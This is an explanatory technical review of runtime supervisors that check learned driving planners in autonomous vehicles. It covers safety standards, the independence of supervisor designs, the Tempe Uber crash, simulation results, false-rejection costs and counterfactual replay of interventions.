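*AutoAgent0* also compares its system with a supervisor that used Responsibility-Sensitive Safety (RSS). On 160 routes, each driven once, SparseDriveV2 succeeded on 63.8 per cent without a supervisor, 55.6 per cent with the RSS supervisor and 83.8 per cent with AutoAgent0. However, the RSS supervisor could replace the planner's trajectory only with a higher-scoring one. In one case it requested braking as animals crossed the road, but the planner's trajectory scored higher and the car did not brake in time. An RSS supervisor with full authority to brake might have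 had fewer collisions, though it could also have spent more time stopped.

Braking after an unsuccessful search gives less assurance than the stored plan in the fail-safe argument. A stored plan passes its check before the car needs it. AutoAgent0 brakes because it has found no acceptable manoeuvre, and each decision by the vision-language model can take seconds. Braking may still be the best option left, and in some tests it turned a likely collision into a stop. But without a plan verified in advance, the car has no guarantee that it can stop in time or in a safe place.

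## What must be independent of the planner?

AutoAgent0's checks missed fewer dangers once they had better information about the surroundings. Many supervisors get this information from the same perception software as the planner. A single perception error can then lead the planner to propose a dangerous trajectory and the supervisor to approve it.

ISO 26262, the functional-safety standard for road vehicles, gives each safety requirement an Automotive Safety Integrity Level (ASIL) from A to D, where D requires the most rigorous development. Törngren and colleagues expect the main driving function of a highly automated car to need level D, because it controls how the whole vehicle behaves. They find it hard to see how engineers could provide the necessary assurance with current methods.

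ASIL decomposition avoids this by letting engineers divide a strict requirement between two components if each can meet it without the other. For example, a level D requirement can become two level B requirements. With a supervised planner, however, the supervisor usually has to meet all of level D, while the planner has no ASIL and needs only ordinary quality management.

The standard permits this division only if the two components are sufficiently independent. A fault in the planner must not disable the supervisor, for example by using up processor time the supervisor needs, and no single fault may make both fail.

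Suppose a planner proposes a dangerous trajectory once every 100 hours of driving, and the supervisor wrongly approves one dangerous trajectory in 10,000. If these errors are independent, a dangerous trajectory gets through about once every million hours. But suppose the planner and supervisor also share perception software that, once every 10,000 hours, misses an object the planner then steers towards. Dangerous trajectories now get through about once every 10,000 hours, and making the supervisor's checks flawless would barely reduce that rate.

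### One object list for both

*Towards Safe Autonomous Driving* (Moller, Neher and colleagues, 2025) applies ASIL decomposition to a planner that engineers cannot certify. The supervisor checks each trajectory on a separate computer but receives the list of surrounding objects and their predicted movements from the main driving software.

If the planner and the supervisor use the same list of objects, and that list omits a stopped truck, the planner may plan a path through the truck. The supervisor will compare the path with the list, find no overlap and approve it, even though both components worked correctly on the information they received.

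Moller and colleagues avoid the problem by assuming that the perception software can meet an ASIL of its own. The planner is then the only uncertified part, and the decomposition is consistent. But modern perception also relies on neural networks, so the assumption moves much of the certification problem from the planner to perception.

According to Törngren and colleagues, ISO 26262 assumes that engineers can find a fault and then fix or tolerate it. Perception also has performance limitations, such as a camera that works less well in direct sunlight. They consider the standard's methods insufficient for these limitations because some always remain and they appear only in particular situations.

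### A separate processor and a deadline

The supervisor must also keep running when the planner's computer crashes or is overloaded. Moller and colleagues found that earlier supervisors often ran as part of the main driving software. They put theirs on an 800-megahertz embedded processor with a real-time operating system, which is designed to run tasks at predictable times. The planner runs on a more powerful computer with an ordinary operating system and sends its trajectories to the supervisor over a network.

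The supervisor first applies a deadline. If t is the present time and t_recv is when the latest valid trajectory arrived, the supervisor requires

t − t_recv ≤ T_max.

If no trajectory arrives in time, the supervisor issues a negative verdict, whether the planner crashed, the computer failed or the calculation was slow. A check of the trajectory's content would miss all these faults, because there would be no trajectory to check. Moller and colleagues cite a maximum response time of 100 milliseconds for automated vehicles, compared with human reaction times of 700 to 1,500 milliseconds.

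Next, the supervisor checks whether the car could drive the trajectory. It limits the acceleration, the curvature and how quickly the curvature changes. At every point, the curvature κ must satisfy

|κ| ≤ tan(δ_max)/L,

where δ_max is the largest steering angle and L is the distance between the axles. For an angle of 35 degrees and a distance of 2.8 metres, the limit is 0.25 per metre, which corresponds to a bend with a radius of four metres.

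This limit rejects bends that are too tight for the steering, but it still allows some that the tyres cannot hold. For example, a bend with a radius of 10 metres satisfies the limit, but taking it at 20 metres per second requires a lateral acceleration of 40 metres per second squared, more than four times what tyres can supply on a dry road. In the prototype, hard cornering only raises a penalty score that can help rank trajectories.

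Moller and colleagues timed the same check on the embedded processor and on a desktop system.

| Time for one trajectory check | Embedded processor | Desktop system |
|---|---|---|
| Average | 1.10 ms | 0.17 ms |
| Longest | 1.20 ms | 1.53 ms |
| Jitter (largest difference from the average) | 9% of the average | 779% of the average |

For a supervisor that must always meet its deadline, the slowest check matters more than the average. The desktop was about six times faster than the embedded processor on average, but its slowest check took longer than the embedded processor's slowest.

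Both worst cases are still far below 100 milliseconds. But the supervisor ran as a standalone task on each machine, so the measurements do not include any delay from a busy planner on the same computer. Message delivery was less regular than the check, particularly under heavy network load, and may be the greater threat to the deadline.

The prototype is also unfinished. It processed recorded trajectories and was not connected to a running planner. The researchers left out a full collision check because the embedded processor had limited computing power, and they plan a simpler one based on overlapping boxes. The 1.10 milliseconds therefore cover only part of a complete supervisor's work. When the researchers inserted artificial gaps between messages, the supervisor detected the delays and logged warnings, but it took no further action because the fallback was not ready.

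### Separate sensors

Törngren and colleagues go further and give the supervisor its own sensors. In their architecture, a nominal channel drives the car, and a supervisor channel monitors it and takes over when necessary. The supervisor's sensors could be developed from those in today's active safety systems. They need to support only a short manoeuvre to a minimal risk condition.

With such sensors, the supervisor might detect the truck missing from the nominal channel's list. But simpler, more cautious perception may also report obstacles that do not exist, and each false alarm can cause needless braking. Törngren and colleagues leave open whether the supervisor can compensate for the nominal channel's performance limitations.

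The two channels still exchange information. The nominal channel sends the supervisor its diagnostic reports, detected objects and planned trajectory, so the supervisor can compare the planned motion with the motion its own sensors measure. The supervisor takes over if the nominal channel reports a critical error or if the car enters a dangerous situation without such a report. The second condition matters for independence because a faulty channel may fail to report its own faults.

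A full copy of the nominal channel would be as hard to certify as the original and would share its design errors, as the copies in a voting system do. Two differently designed channels might avoid sharing errors, but engineers would then have to decide which channel to trust when the two disagree.

The supervisor can fail too, possibly long before the car needs it. It therefore regularly sends a "live signal" to the nominal channel. If the signal stops, the nominal channel can bring the car to a minimal risk condition while that channel still works. But a supervisor with the wrong braking figure in its software could keep sending the signal while approving dangerous trajectories. Törngren and colleagues therefore also call for careful development of the supervisor and error detection inside it.

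Neither channel is responsible for detecting common-cause faults during the drive, meaning faults that affect both channels at once. Engineers have to prevent these at the design stage. Törngren and colleagues proposed this architecture but had not yet built or tested it.

### Checking the fallback as well as the planner

*Safety Architecture for Autonomous Vehicles* (Koopman, Wagner and colleagues, 2021), a patent held by Carnegie Mellon University, describes two channels, each with its own planner and its own checker, called a safety gate. The primary channel plans the normal trip, and the "safing" channel keeps a plan ready to stop the vehicle. Because a gate checks every plan, neither planner has to be trusted. Black-Box Simplex also allows both controllers to be unverified, but it uses one decision module to check them.

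A gate that rejects a plan sends nothing onwards. At the end of the chain, a trusted selector uses the primary command if it arrives and otherwise the safing command. If neither arrives, the selector triggers a basic stop, for example by braking and cutting the throttle.

A collision-free primary plan can still take the vehicle somewhere where the safing plan no longer works. The safing channel therefore also produces a "permissive envelope", a set of limits on quantities such as acceleration and changes in curvature. The primary gate rejects any plan outside these limits.

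The architecture repeats this pattern in a planning stage, which chooses a path, and an execution stage, which turns the path into speed and steering commands. The table shows what would happen, according to the patent, when individual parts fail.

| Failed part | Vehicle's response |
|---|---|
| Primary planner, or its gate | Follows the safing plan and stops at the side of the road |
| Safing planner | Follows the last approved safing plan and stops at the side of the road |
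| Gate for the safing planner | Receives no new plans and executes a safing trajectory |
| Either gate in the execution stage | Makes the basic stop |

If the primary gate in the execution stage crashes, the vehicle makes the basic stop even though the safing channel still works. Koopman and colleagues note that this stop meets the safety requirement but is unnecessary. The example system ran with a simulated vehicle and simulated lidar, and the patent does not give the number of trials.

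In every gate failure in the table, the gate crashes and stops producing output. A gate that keeps running but approves a dangerous plan would be much worse, because the selector would pass the command on. Engineers therefore have to develop the gates and the selector to a high standard, but they don't have to do this for either planner.

Both planners and their gates also read the same occupancy grid, a map that divides the surroundings into free and occupied squares. Koopman and colleagues assume that the vehicle's model of its surroundings shows every obstacle. If a truck were missing from the grid, all four components would fail to account for it.

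An optional third channel can use separate equipment. At a test site, people could carry radio beacons that report their positions, and the vehicle would stop if anyone came too close. This could protect a worker who is missing from the grid, but pedestrians on public roads do not carry beacons.

### openpilot's safety firmware

A supervisor can avoid perception errors by checking only things that require no perception. The open-source driver-assistance software openpilot, from comma.ai, takes this approach. It replaces a car's built-in ACC and lane-keeping functions, and a neural network helps decide how the car should move. The safety firmware runs on a separate microcontroller, called a panda, which connects the device running openpilot to the car's internal network.

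comma.ai describes the firmware's main rules in *Understanding the openpilot Safety Model*. The firmware lets control messages through only after the driver has turned on cruise control, and it must block them as soon as the driver presses the brake. It also limits how the messages can move the car, so that the driver has time to react.

According to *Safety*, a page of openpilot's documentation, a car steering as hard as openpilot's limits allow takes 0.9 seconds to move one metre sideways. That is within the range of human reaction times that Moller and colleagues cite, so a driver with slow reactions may intervene too late to keep the car within a metre of its path.

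None of these checks depends on the neural network. comma.ai therefore tells users they may experiment with the driving model, the controls and even the sensors, as long as they leave the panda code and the driver monitoring alone. An experimental cruise control can then run under the same firmware as the standard one.

The drawback is that the firmware cannot check whether the road ahead is clear. Suppose it limits acceleration to 2 metres per second squared, and a modified openpilot fails to detect a stopped truck and requests an acceleration of 1. The request is within the limit, so the firmware passes it on and the driver has to brake. Blocking the message would not stop the car in time either, because the firmware has no emergency manoeuvre of its own.

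comma.ai's position is that in a driver-assistance system, "doing nothing is always a safe option". This holds only if the driver is paying attention, which the documentation requires at all times. Without a driver, doing nothing would leave a moving car with nobody in control.

*opendbc*, the project that contains the firmware, publishes the code and lists automated tests for each supported car variant. The tests must run every line of the safety code, but running every line does not show that the code handles every combination of inputs correctly. The firmware blocks all messages by default when it starts. The project lists automatic emergency braking only as a longer-term goal.

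Other claims come only from the developers. The documentation states that they observe ISO 26262 guidelines, but it cites no independent assessment and gives no warranty. It also does not report how often the firmware blocks a dangerous command on the road.

### Waymo's validation layer

Waymo's taxis have no driver, so Waymo has to check for hazards that openpilot leaves to the driver. Its *10 AI Lessons from Driving 200+ Million Fully Autonomous Miles* (2026) describes an "independent onboard validation layer" that checks every trajectory the driving software proposes against physical limits and traffic laws. Waymo calls this layer a "hard backstop" against trajectories that break a limit or risk a collision.

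Waymo presents this layer as an answer to the weaknesses of learned planners. Srikanth Thirumalai, its vice president of onboard software, warned in an interview for Axios' *Waymo says there's no AI shortcut to self-driving* (2026) that even the best AI models still hallucinate. He saw a risk in competitors' growing reliance on single systems for the whole driving task.

Unlike a classic Simplex supervisor, Waymo's validation layer is itself "AI-based". Waymo lists reinforcement learning and reasoning inspired by generative AI among the layer's techniques. These may help it judge complicated traffic, but they make it harder to verify than a short program that compares stopping distances.

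It is also unclear how independent the layer is. Waymo's *Demonstrably Safe AI For Autonomous Driving* (2025) calls the layer separate, but also describes a large learned model, called a foundation model, that underlies the company's driving software. One part of this model, the World Decoder, generates both the vehicle's trajectories and signals for validating them. If the onboard layer relies on those signals, an error in the shared model could affect both the trajectory and the check. Waymo combines cameras, lidar and radar, which makes it less likely that every sensor misses the same object, but does not prevent errors that arise after their data are combined.

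Waymo has disclosed that a second check exists and what kinds of limits it applies. It claims, but has not shown, that the checker is independent and effective as a backstop. Neither post identifies the checker's own sensors or processor, gives it an ASIL, or reports how often it rejects a trajectory and what the car does next.

The 2025 post also reports more than a tenfold reduction in serious-injury crashes compared with human drivers. This figure covers the whole service, including its sensors, maps and choice of operating area, so it does not measure what the validation layer contributes.

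### The Tempe crash

On 18 March 2018, an experimental Uber vehicle struck and killed Elaine Herzberg as she walked her bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. According to the US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) report *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian*, the vehicle was a modified Volvo XC90 controlled by Uber's own driving system, with an operator in the driver's seat.

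The system detected Herzberg 5.6 seconds before impact and tracked her until the crash, but never correctly classified her as a pedestrian or predicted her path, according to the NTSB finding quoted in Bus & Motorcoach News' *Plenty of blame for pedestrian fatality involving experimental autonomous vehicle*. Smart Cities Dive reported that the classification changed several times between vehicle, pedestrian and "other". According to *Blind Spot*, an article from the education company DeepLearning.AI, each change reset the tracking, so the system did not recognise that she was moving into the car's path.

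A supervisor that used the same predictions would have made the same error, even if it ran on a separate processor. A supervisor that used her measured position and allowed for every way she might move would have depended much less on labeling her correctly.

The Volvo came with its own automatic emergency braking, which could have provided a second check. Uber disabled it whenever the experimental system was driving. Streetsblog USA reported that, according to Uber officials, the two systems were incompatible, so Uber could not build its own on top of Volvo's at the time.

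Uber's system detected that a collision was imminent only 1.2 seconds before impact, then delayed its own braking for a second. According to *Blind Spot*, Uber had disabled the system's emergency braking and steering because they were known to behave erratically, and the car was to slow down gradually instead. KPBS (2019) reported that the NTSB found the braking system was not designed to avoid an imminent collision.

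Braking one second later can greatly increase the speed of a crash. A car travelling at 18 metres per second (about 40 miles per hour) is 1.2 seconds from an obstacle 21.6 metres away. If it immediately brakes at 7 metres per second squared, it hits the obstacle at about 4.6 metres per second. If it waits one second before braking equally hard, it hits at about 16.5 metres per second. This calculation is rough because real brakes take time to reach full force, so both impacts would be somewhat faster.

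Uber relied on the operator to intervene when its system failed. The NTSB found that she had been looking down towards the centre console, where she had placed her phone. Five months earlier, Uber had reduced the number of operators in each test vehicle from two to one.

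## How well do supervisors protect learned planners?

Researchers measure how much a supervisor helps by running the same planner through the same simulated situations with and without it, because a single crash like the one in Tempe cannot show the difference. They count collisions, but they also need to record how often the supervisor intervened and how far the car got, since a supervisor could prevent every collision by never letting the car move.

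### From lane changes to a driver trained to crash

*Runtime Safety Assurance for Learning-enabled Control of Autonomous Driving Vehicles* (Chen, Sun and colleagues, 2021) reports an early test of this kind. The design, Simplex-Drive, supervises a driving controller trained by deep reinforcement learning. The fallback controller uses velocity obstacles, the sets of velocities that would lead to a collision with a nearby vehicle. A verified unit switches between the two controllers.

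Chen and colleagues simulated lane changes in dense traffic. They report that the car always stayed safe without losing performance, even when the learned controller drifted away from safe states. Their proof holds for the design under its stated assumptions, but the performance claim is based on one simulated manoeuvre.

In *Safety enforcement for autonomous driving on a simulated highway using Asmeta models@run.time*, Bombarda, Bonfanti and colleagues counted crashes by two kinds of driving agent from the ABZ 2025 case study, both trained by reinforcement learning. Training penalised the ordinary agent for collisions and rewarded the adversarial agent for them. Once or twice a second, the agent chose to speed up, slow down, hold its speed or change lanes.

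The supervisor was an abstract state machine, a formal model built from if-then rules. Its main rule replaced the agent's action with "slow down" when the gap ahead was shorter than the distance required by Responsibility-Sensitive Safety (RSS). Each set-up had 50 runs of up to 100 simulated seconds. Crashes ended 210 of the 400 runs without the supervisor and 1 of the 800 runs with it.

The adversarial agent crashed in every run, accounting for 200 of those 210 crashes. The ordinary agent never crashed on a single-lane road, but it crashed in 10 of 100 runs on a three-lane road. With the supervisor, it had no crashes in 100 three-lane runs, a result compatible with a crash rate of about 3 per cent. The experiment is therefore strong evidence that simple rules can protect against crashes by an adversarial agent, but weaker evidence that they can do so for an ordinary one.

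The only crash under supervision happened when the agent made one decision a second. The supervisor could observe only the four nearest vehicles ahead, so it did not detect a vehicle in the car's own lane until the car was overtaking another one. At two decisions a second, the same set-up had no crashes in 100 runs.

The next table gives the results for the ordinary agent on the single-lane road, at one decision a second.

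| Supervisor's rule | Crashes in 50 runs | Average distance | Share of actions changed |
|---|---|---|---|
| No supervisor | 0 | 0.97 km | None |
| Keep a worst-case distance | 0 | 0.08 km | 14.7% |
| Keep the RSS distance for the current speeds | 0 | 0.89 km | 21.1% |
| The same, and speed up when the gap is large | 0 | 1.44 km | 40.3% |

The worst-case rule assumes the car is at top speed and the vehicle ahead is stationary. Under this rule the car covered only 80 metres, yet the supervisor changed the fewest actions. The supervisor slowed the car until the vehicle ahead was out of range, which left nothing to check, and the agent slowed to a halt by itself. A low intervention count can therefore mean that the car has stopped. In the last row, many of the interventions made the car go faster, so not every intervention indicates danger.

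The adversarial agent, which always tried to speed up, covered 1.47 kilometres without a crash under the rule for current speeds, farther than the ordinary agent. The supervisor replaced about half of the adversarial agent's actions.

### Repairing a plan to fit traffic rules

Slowing down cannot correct every mistake, since a car can break the law by waiting at a green light. In *REDriver*, Sun, Poskitt and colleagues (2024) describe a supervisor that changes the planned trajectory instead. They tested it on the Apollo driving system, using Chinese traffic laws written in signal temporal logic. They treat Apollo's planner as a black box and do not describe it as learned, so the results are evidence about the repair method rather than about learned planners.

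REDriver uses the signed margin explained earlier, which shows how far a trajectory is from breaking a rule. When the margin falls below a threshold, REDriver works as follows:

1. It finds the earliest moment at which the margin is too small.
2. It calculates how strongly the margin at that moment depends on each quantity the car can control, such as its speed or position.
3. It changes the quantity with the strongest effect, by an amount meant to bring the margin up to the threshold.
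4. If the change makes the margin worse, it halves the change until the margin improves.

In one REDriver example, the planned trajectory would carry the car past the stop line as the light turns red. The rule applies within two metres of the line. After six seconds the planned position is 8.15 metres from the line, so the margin is 6.15, below the threshold of 10. The margin has a gradient of 0.5 with respect to both the distance to the stop line and the distance to the junction. REDriver therefore moves the planned position back by (10 − 6.15)/0.5, or 7.7 metres. Because this increases both distances, the margin rises to 13.85, more than necessary.

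REDriver leaves the rest of the trajectory unchanged. It does not model how position, speed and steering depend on one another, so the car may be unable to follow the repaired trajectory exactly.

Sun and colleagues tested three junctions where Apollo was known to break the law, with 100 runs for each setting.

| Junction | Lawful runs, Apollo alone | Lawful runs, threshold 0.6 | Lawful runs, threshold 1.0 | Trajectories repaired, threshold 0.6 | Trajectories repaired, threshold 1.0 |
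|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Double-lined | 40 | 98 | 80 | 6.1% | 17.3% |
| Single-direction | 18 | 91 | 35 | 3.0% | 42.6% |
| T-junction | 45 | 55 | 43 | 8.1% | 52.1% |

Many lawful trajectories have a margin of exactly 1. With a threshold of 1.0, REDriver started to repair trajectories that needed no repair, and the car drove worse. At the T-junction, REDriver did slightly worse than Apollo alone.

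REDriver did not slow the vehicle's progress at the better threshold. At the first two junctions, Apollo had been stopping when it had room to pass, and REDriver made it go. The average trip through the double-lined junction fell from 71 to 45 seconds. Traffic was heavy at the T-junction, and Apollo sometimes issued a stop command that takes priority over any trajectory, so some repairs had no effect. The tests measure whether the vehicle obeys traffic law in situations chosen because Apollo failed in them, and they do not count collisions.

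### Results from 2026

In more recent work, the planners are neural networks that turn sensor data directly into a trajectory. In *Closed-Loop Refinement and Execution for Learned Driving Planners*, Hu, Wang and colleagues (2026) tested three of these planners on Bench2Drive, a set of simulated routes with situations such as cut-ins and crossing pedestrians. They left each planner unchanged and added a layer that both checks and refines its trajectory.

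The added layer uses the planner's trajectory as a starting point and optimises several alternatives, including braking, speeding up and moving sideways. It rejects any that would come within five centimetres of another road user's predicted outline during the next three seconds. The car follows the best remaining trajectory. If none passes, the car follows the centre of the route at its present speed, whereas the system in *AutoAgent0* would brake. Separately, a forward radar limits the speed and can trigger full braking.

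| Planner | Routes | Collisions, planner alone | Collisions, with added layer | Average route completed, planner alone | Average route completed, with added layer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| VAD | 220 | 117 | 97 | 55.7% | 71.5% |
| UniAD | 11 | 17 | 9 | 59.0% | 61.0% |
| DriveTransformer | 11 | 20 | 5 | 85.4% | 71.1% |

VAD drove farther with the added layer, so its collisions per kilometre fell from 8.19 to 5.62, a larger proportional drop than in its total collisions. It still collided about every 180 metres and succeeded on only 28.6 per cent of routes, up from 20.9. One likely reason for these poor results is that the layer relies on the planner's predictions of how others will move, so only the radar is unaffected when those predictions are wrong.

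In a smaller test on 36 routes, adding the radar and a smoother braking rule to the refined trajectories improved comfort, cutting the average change in the brake command by more than half. Collisions fell from 16 to 10. However, refinement adds 100 milliseconds per step to VAD's 132. The simulator waited for the calculation, which a real car could not do.

Other results from 2026 range from complete success to no measurable effect. *Sampling-Based Safety Filter with Probabilistic Restrictiveness Guarantee* (2026) describes tests of a supervisor at a simulated junction without traffic lights. The original controller had 4 collisions in 100 cases with three vehicles, 12 in 100 with four, and 15 in 100 with five. The supervisor prevented all of these collisions but also intervened in some cases that would have ended safely.

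By contrast, *Barrier Function Conformal Safety Clearance Certification with CVaR for Driving Trajectory Selection* (2026) reports 50 pairs of runs with PDM-Closed, a rule-based planner. In one scene the supervisor increased the clearance to other road users from 0.73 to 1.12 metres. But across all the runs, the differences in clearance were mostly too small to distinguish from chance, and the paper claims no improvement in safety. When a planner already keeps a safe distance, a supervisor has few chances to improve on it, so detecting a benefit would take many more runs.

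### Why safety and completion are separate measures

DriveTransformer had a quarter as many collisions with the added layer, but it completed less of each route. This trade-off was stronger when Hu and colleagues removed the part of their method that rewards progress. On 36 routes, VAD's collisions fell from 10 to 2, but its completed routes fell from 22 to 15.

The collision rate also fell, from 3.18 to 0.79 per kilometre, but this does not show which version was safer. Hu and colleagues warn that a stalled car may never reach the place where the dangerous situation occurs. A fairer comparison would include only the dangerous situations that both versions reached.

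A trip can also fail without any dangerous driving. In *Mission-Level Runtime Assurance Framework for Autonomous Driving*, Tsai and Hariri (2026) gave a simulated car the mission of passing certain checkpoints, avoiding restricted areas and reaching a goal before its fuel budget ran out. They inserted faults into the planner's high-level commands. A faulty command might, for example, skip a checkpoint while keeping the car well clear of other traffic.

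They compared supervisors over 108 runs each, with random traffic and fault times.

| Supervisor | Missions completed | Detection rate for mission faults | Fallbacks per run |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 44% | 0% | 0 |
| Collision avoidance | 40% | 0% | 49.6 |
| Simplex, vehicle safety only | 44% | 0% | 1.4 |
| Mission rules, current state only | 44% | 41% | 30.3 |
| Vehicle safety and mission rules, several steps ahead | 73% | 59% | 5.4 |

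The Simplex version, adapted from the design by Chen and colleagues, detected no mission faults because it checks only for dangers on the road and has no rule about checkpoints or fuel. The zeros therefore do not mean that these supervisors performed badly at the checks they were designed to make.

The fourth row is more informative. Its monitor knew the mission rules but checked only the current state, and by the time it reacted, the mission was often beyond saving. A check has to cover what will still be possible later, which is also the reasoning behind recoverable states. The successful supervisor predicts where each command would lead. The car completed 52 per cent of missions when the supervisor looked one step ahead and 72 per cent when it looked four steps ahead, with almost no further gain at eight.

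The planner in these runs followed fixed rules, but Tsai and Hariri also tested a learned driving policy, with 36 runs per set-up. It completed 28 per cent of missions alone, 25 per cent with the vehicle-level Simplex supervisor and 75 per cent with the mission check. The margins of error are about 15 percentage points, so only the improvement with the mission check is clear.

Tsai and Hariri analysed 30 runs in which the mission failed despite their own supervisor. In all 30, the supervisor had detected a problem and activated its fallback. The fallback could only follow the lane and slow down, so it could not take the car back to a checkpoint it had missed. In 24 of the runs, the failure also involved a breach of vehicle safety, often in dense traffic.

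### The cost of false rejections

A false rejection occurs when the supervisor rejects a command that was safe. Even a low rate of false rejections can cause frequent needless interventions because the supervisor checks so many commands. A supervisor that checks ten commands a second checks 36,000 an hour. If it wrongly rejects one safe command in 10,000, and the errors are independent, it intervenes needlessly 3.6 times an hour on average.

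Needless interventions can easily outnumber useful ones. If the planner proposes something dangerous once every 100 hours, as in the earlier example, the supervisor intervenes needlessly about 360 times for each real danger. To cut that to one, it could wrongly reject no more than one in 3.6 million safe commands.

Measured rates of rejecting acceptable commands can be much higher. In fault-free runs, the supervisor built by Tsai and Hariri rejected between 1 and 11 per cent of such commands, depending on how far ahead it looked. The averages they report for these runs are all multiples of one-sixth, which suggests only six runs per setting, too few to show which setting is best.

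Errors in successive checks are also unlikely to be independent, because the scene hardly changes in a tenth of a second. A shadow that looks like an obstacle in one check will probably look like one in the next. If false rejections come in groups of ten, 3.6 an hour means one event about every three hours, but each lasts a full second.

How long a braking event lasts matters to the driver behind. In the earlier example, a driver follows 20 metres behind at 20 metres per second. Suppose now that the supervised car brakes briefly for no reason and then holds its new speed.

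| Needless braking by the car ahead | Closest gap |
|---|---|
| 8 m/s² for 0.1 seconds | About 19 m |
| 8 m/s² for 1 second | About 11 m |
| 8 m/s² for 2 seconds | Collision |
| 4 m/s² for 2 seconds | About 15 m |

A supervisor that wrongly brakes hard for two seconds can cause a rear-end crash, the kind of crash it is meant to prevent. Tests that count only the supervised car's frontal collisions would miss this harm, as would simulations in which the traffic behind always reacts perfectly.

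### Tighter models and graded responses

Less pessimistic assumptions can reduce a supervisor's needless braking. When Bombarda and colleagues replaced worst-case speeds with measured speeds, the ordinary agent's average distance rose from 0.08 to 0.89 kilometres, still without a crash. Checking twice a second instead of once shortened the response time in the RSS formula. The share of actions the supervisor changed then fell from 21.1 to 15.5 per cent, and the average distance rose to 0.98 kilometres.

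These changes were safe because the new assumptions were also true in the simulator. A supervisor can also become less cautious by ignoring real possibilities. Hu and colleagues check each trajectory only against the most likely motion of each road user. When they included every motion with a probability of at least 10 per cent, the share of cases with no acceptable trajectory rose from 11.2 to 22.6 per cent. Leaving out the less likely motions therefore avoids many rejections, including some that would have been right.

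Another approach is to match the response to the danger. In the system built by Hu and colleagues, the radar sets a speed limit v from the distance d to the nearest object that the car is approaching:

0.4v + v²/8 ≤ d − 2.

The formula for the speed limit assumes a response time of 0.4 seconds and braking at 4 metres per second squared, with two metres to spare. At a distance of 22 metres, the limit is about 11.2 metres per second. A car slightly above the limit brakes lightly, and the braking grows with the excess speed, so a brief radar error usually causes a small change in speed instead of an emergency stop. The car can still brake fully if a collision is close for several checks in a row.

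Gentle corrections can also come too late, as in the wall example, where the smallest permitted change left the car needing full braking a moment later. *Non-Myopic Safety Filtering with Learned Intervention Cost-to-Go* (2026) addresses this with a neural network that estimates how much intervention each command will require later. In 100 simulated collision-avoidance cases, the average amount of intervention was about half that of a conventional barrier-function supervisor. The barrier condition still limits every command, so under the stated assumptions a poor estimate can make the ride worse but not unsafe.

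## What does a safe supervised drive show about the planner?

Suppose a test car with an experimental planner and a supervisor drives 10,000 kilometres without a crash. Its developers might want to make three claims:

- The supervised vehicle is safe.
- The supervisor works.
- The planner would be safe without the supervisor.

The drive is direct evidence for the first claim, because the planner and the supervisor produced the result together. How well it supports the other two depends on what the supervisor did. If the supervisor never intervened, the planner drove the whole distance itself, so the drive is as good a test of the planner as an unsupervised drive, but it hardly tests the supervisor. If the supervisor intervened often, the safe result alone doesn't show whether it prevented many crashes or none.

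A clean record is therefore only weak evidence for the third claim. Under one of the supervisor's rules, the agent that Bombarda and colleagues had trained to crash drove farther than the ordinary agent and did not crash. Someone who knew only its distance and crash count might have thought it was the better driver.

A correcting supervisor makes the planner's part even harder to isolate, because it may change the planner's commands slightly in many cycles. Only the distance covered with unchanged commands counts as the planner's own driving.

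### The unobserved outcome

When a supervisor brakes, nobody can observe what the planner would have done next. Salako and Muhammad (2026) point out in *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software* that a safe outcome after braking does not show that the braking was necessary.

They illustrate the problem with an invented log. The table shows four of its entries.

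| Distance to object | Closing speed | Supervisor's decision | Correct decision | Basis for the correct decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 23.1 m | 7.5 m/s | Intervene | Intervene | Reconstruction |
| 22.4 m | 7.3 m/s | Intervene | Allow | Reconstruction |
| 21.6 m | 7.1 m/s | Allow | Allow | Later recording |
| 20.9 m | 7.3 m/s | Allow | Intervene | Later recording |

When the supervisor allows a command, the recording of what follows usually shows whether that was right, but after an intervention, engineers have to reconstruct what would have happened without it. In the first row, contact is about three seconds away. If the object keeps its speed, the planner could wait another second and still avoid it by braking at 1.8 metres per second squared, but it is not known whether the planner would have done so.

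The distances and closing speeds are similar in all four rows, but the correct decisions differ. Engineers therefore need the full record of each event, including the planned trajectory, to judge an intervention.

### Replaying the drive in simulation

To reconstruct the outcome, engineers can start a simulation just before the intervention and let the planner continue. Waymo used this method for test cars in which a human operator could take over, and it would work in the same way for an automatic supervisor. Schwall, Daniel and colleagues (2020), in *Waymo Public Road Safety Performance Data*, describe the procedure:

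1. They gave the driving software the car's state just before the takeover and the recorded sensor data, and simulated the car's next few seconds. They used the software version from the original drive, because later versions had benefited from lessons learned from the same events.
2. They checked whether the simulated car overlapped with the recorded position of any other road user.
3. If it did, they replaced that road user's recorded motion with a model of how people brake or swerve to avoid a collision, and checked again.

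The third step matters when the planner's choice would have changed what other road users did. Suppose the car slows for a pedestrian who is not going to cross, and the operator takes over and speeds up again. In the simulation, the car keeps slowing and the recorded vehicle behind runs into it, though a real driver would probably have slowed too.

The data covered 6.1 million miles around Phoenix, almost all with an operator in the car. More than 99.9 per cent of takeovers led to no contact in simulation. Even so, 27 of the paper's 47 contacts happened only in simulation, so a count of real contacts would have missed more than half. The paper lists 18 contacts as actual and 29 as simulated because it groups two real contacts, which would have been more severe without the operator, with the simulated ones.

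Some results depend on a judgement about the other driver. In one simulated event, a vehicle travelling the wrong way hit the stopped Waymo car at 29 miles per hour. Schwall and colleagues assumed that the wrong-way driver was too impaired or tired to react, but an alert driver might have steered away. Their model also assumes a single response to each situation, although real drivers vary. They call such simulations "informative, but not definitive". The method could also miss a crash caused by another driver's reaction, since it models reactions only when the recorded positions overlap.

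Replay is most reliable for about the first second. *How Can Driving World Models Do Counterfactual Prediction?* (2026) explains that drivers take about that long to perceive a change and react, so until then their recorded motion is a reasonable guide to how they would have moved.

Recorded traffic can be badly misleading once a car departs from its recorded path. *ReactSim-Bench* (Zhang, Peng and colleagues, 2026) collected 2,636 such scenes in which the surrounding vehicles need to respond. When those vehicles repeated their recorded motion, 83.46 per cent of the scenes contained a collision with the car. The researchers chose scenes with conflicts that reasonable drivers could avoid, so this is not a typical rate, but it shows how many false crashes a replay can produce when the other vehicles don't react.

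When simulated vehicles react to the planner, the result depends on the driver model that controls them. *REINS* (2026) tested two planners in recorded motorway traffic. When nearby vehicles followed the Intelligent Driver Model instead of their recorded motion, one planner's collision rate rose from 6.12 to 6.94 per cent and the other's from 12.78 to 15.36 per cent. The model may have caused some of the extra collisions, because *nuPlan-R* (2025) found that it reacts late in complex traffic.

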